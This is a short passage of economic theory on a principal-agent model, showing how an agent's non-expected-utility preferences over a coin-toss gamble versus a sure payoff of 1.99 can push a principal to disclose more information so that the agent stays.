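The model has one period and no exit, but its numbers suggest that a principal might have trouble getting such an agent to stay. Suppose leaving brings a guaranteed payoff of 1.99 and staying brings gamble a or b, depending on a coin toss. If the agent must decide before the toss, he leaves. If he can wait for the result, he stays whichever gamble he gets. An agent who maximised his expected payoff would stay before the toss if he would stay after either result. The argument for withholding information relies on this kind of averaging over the results, so with these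 preferences the principal may have to tell an agent more to keep him from leaving.
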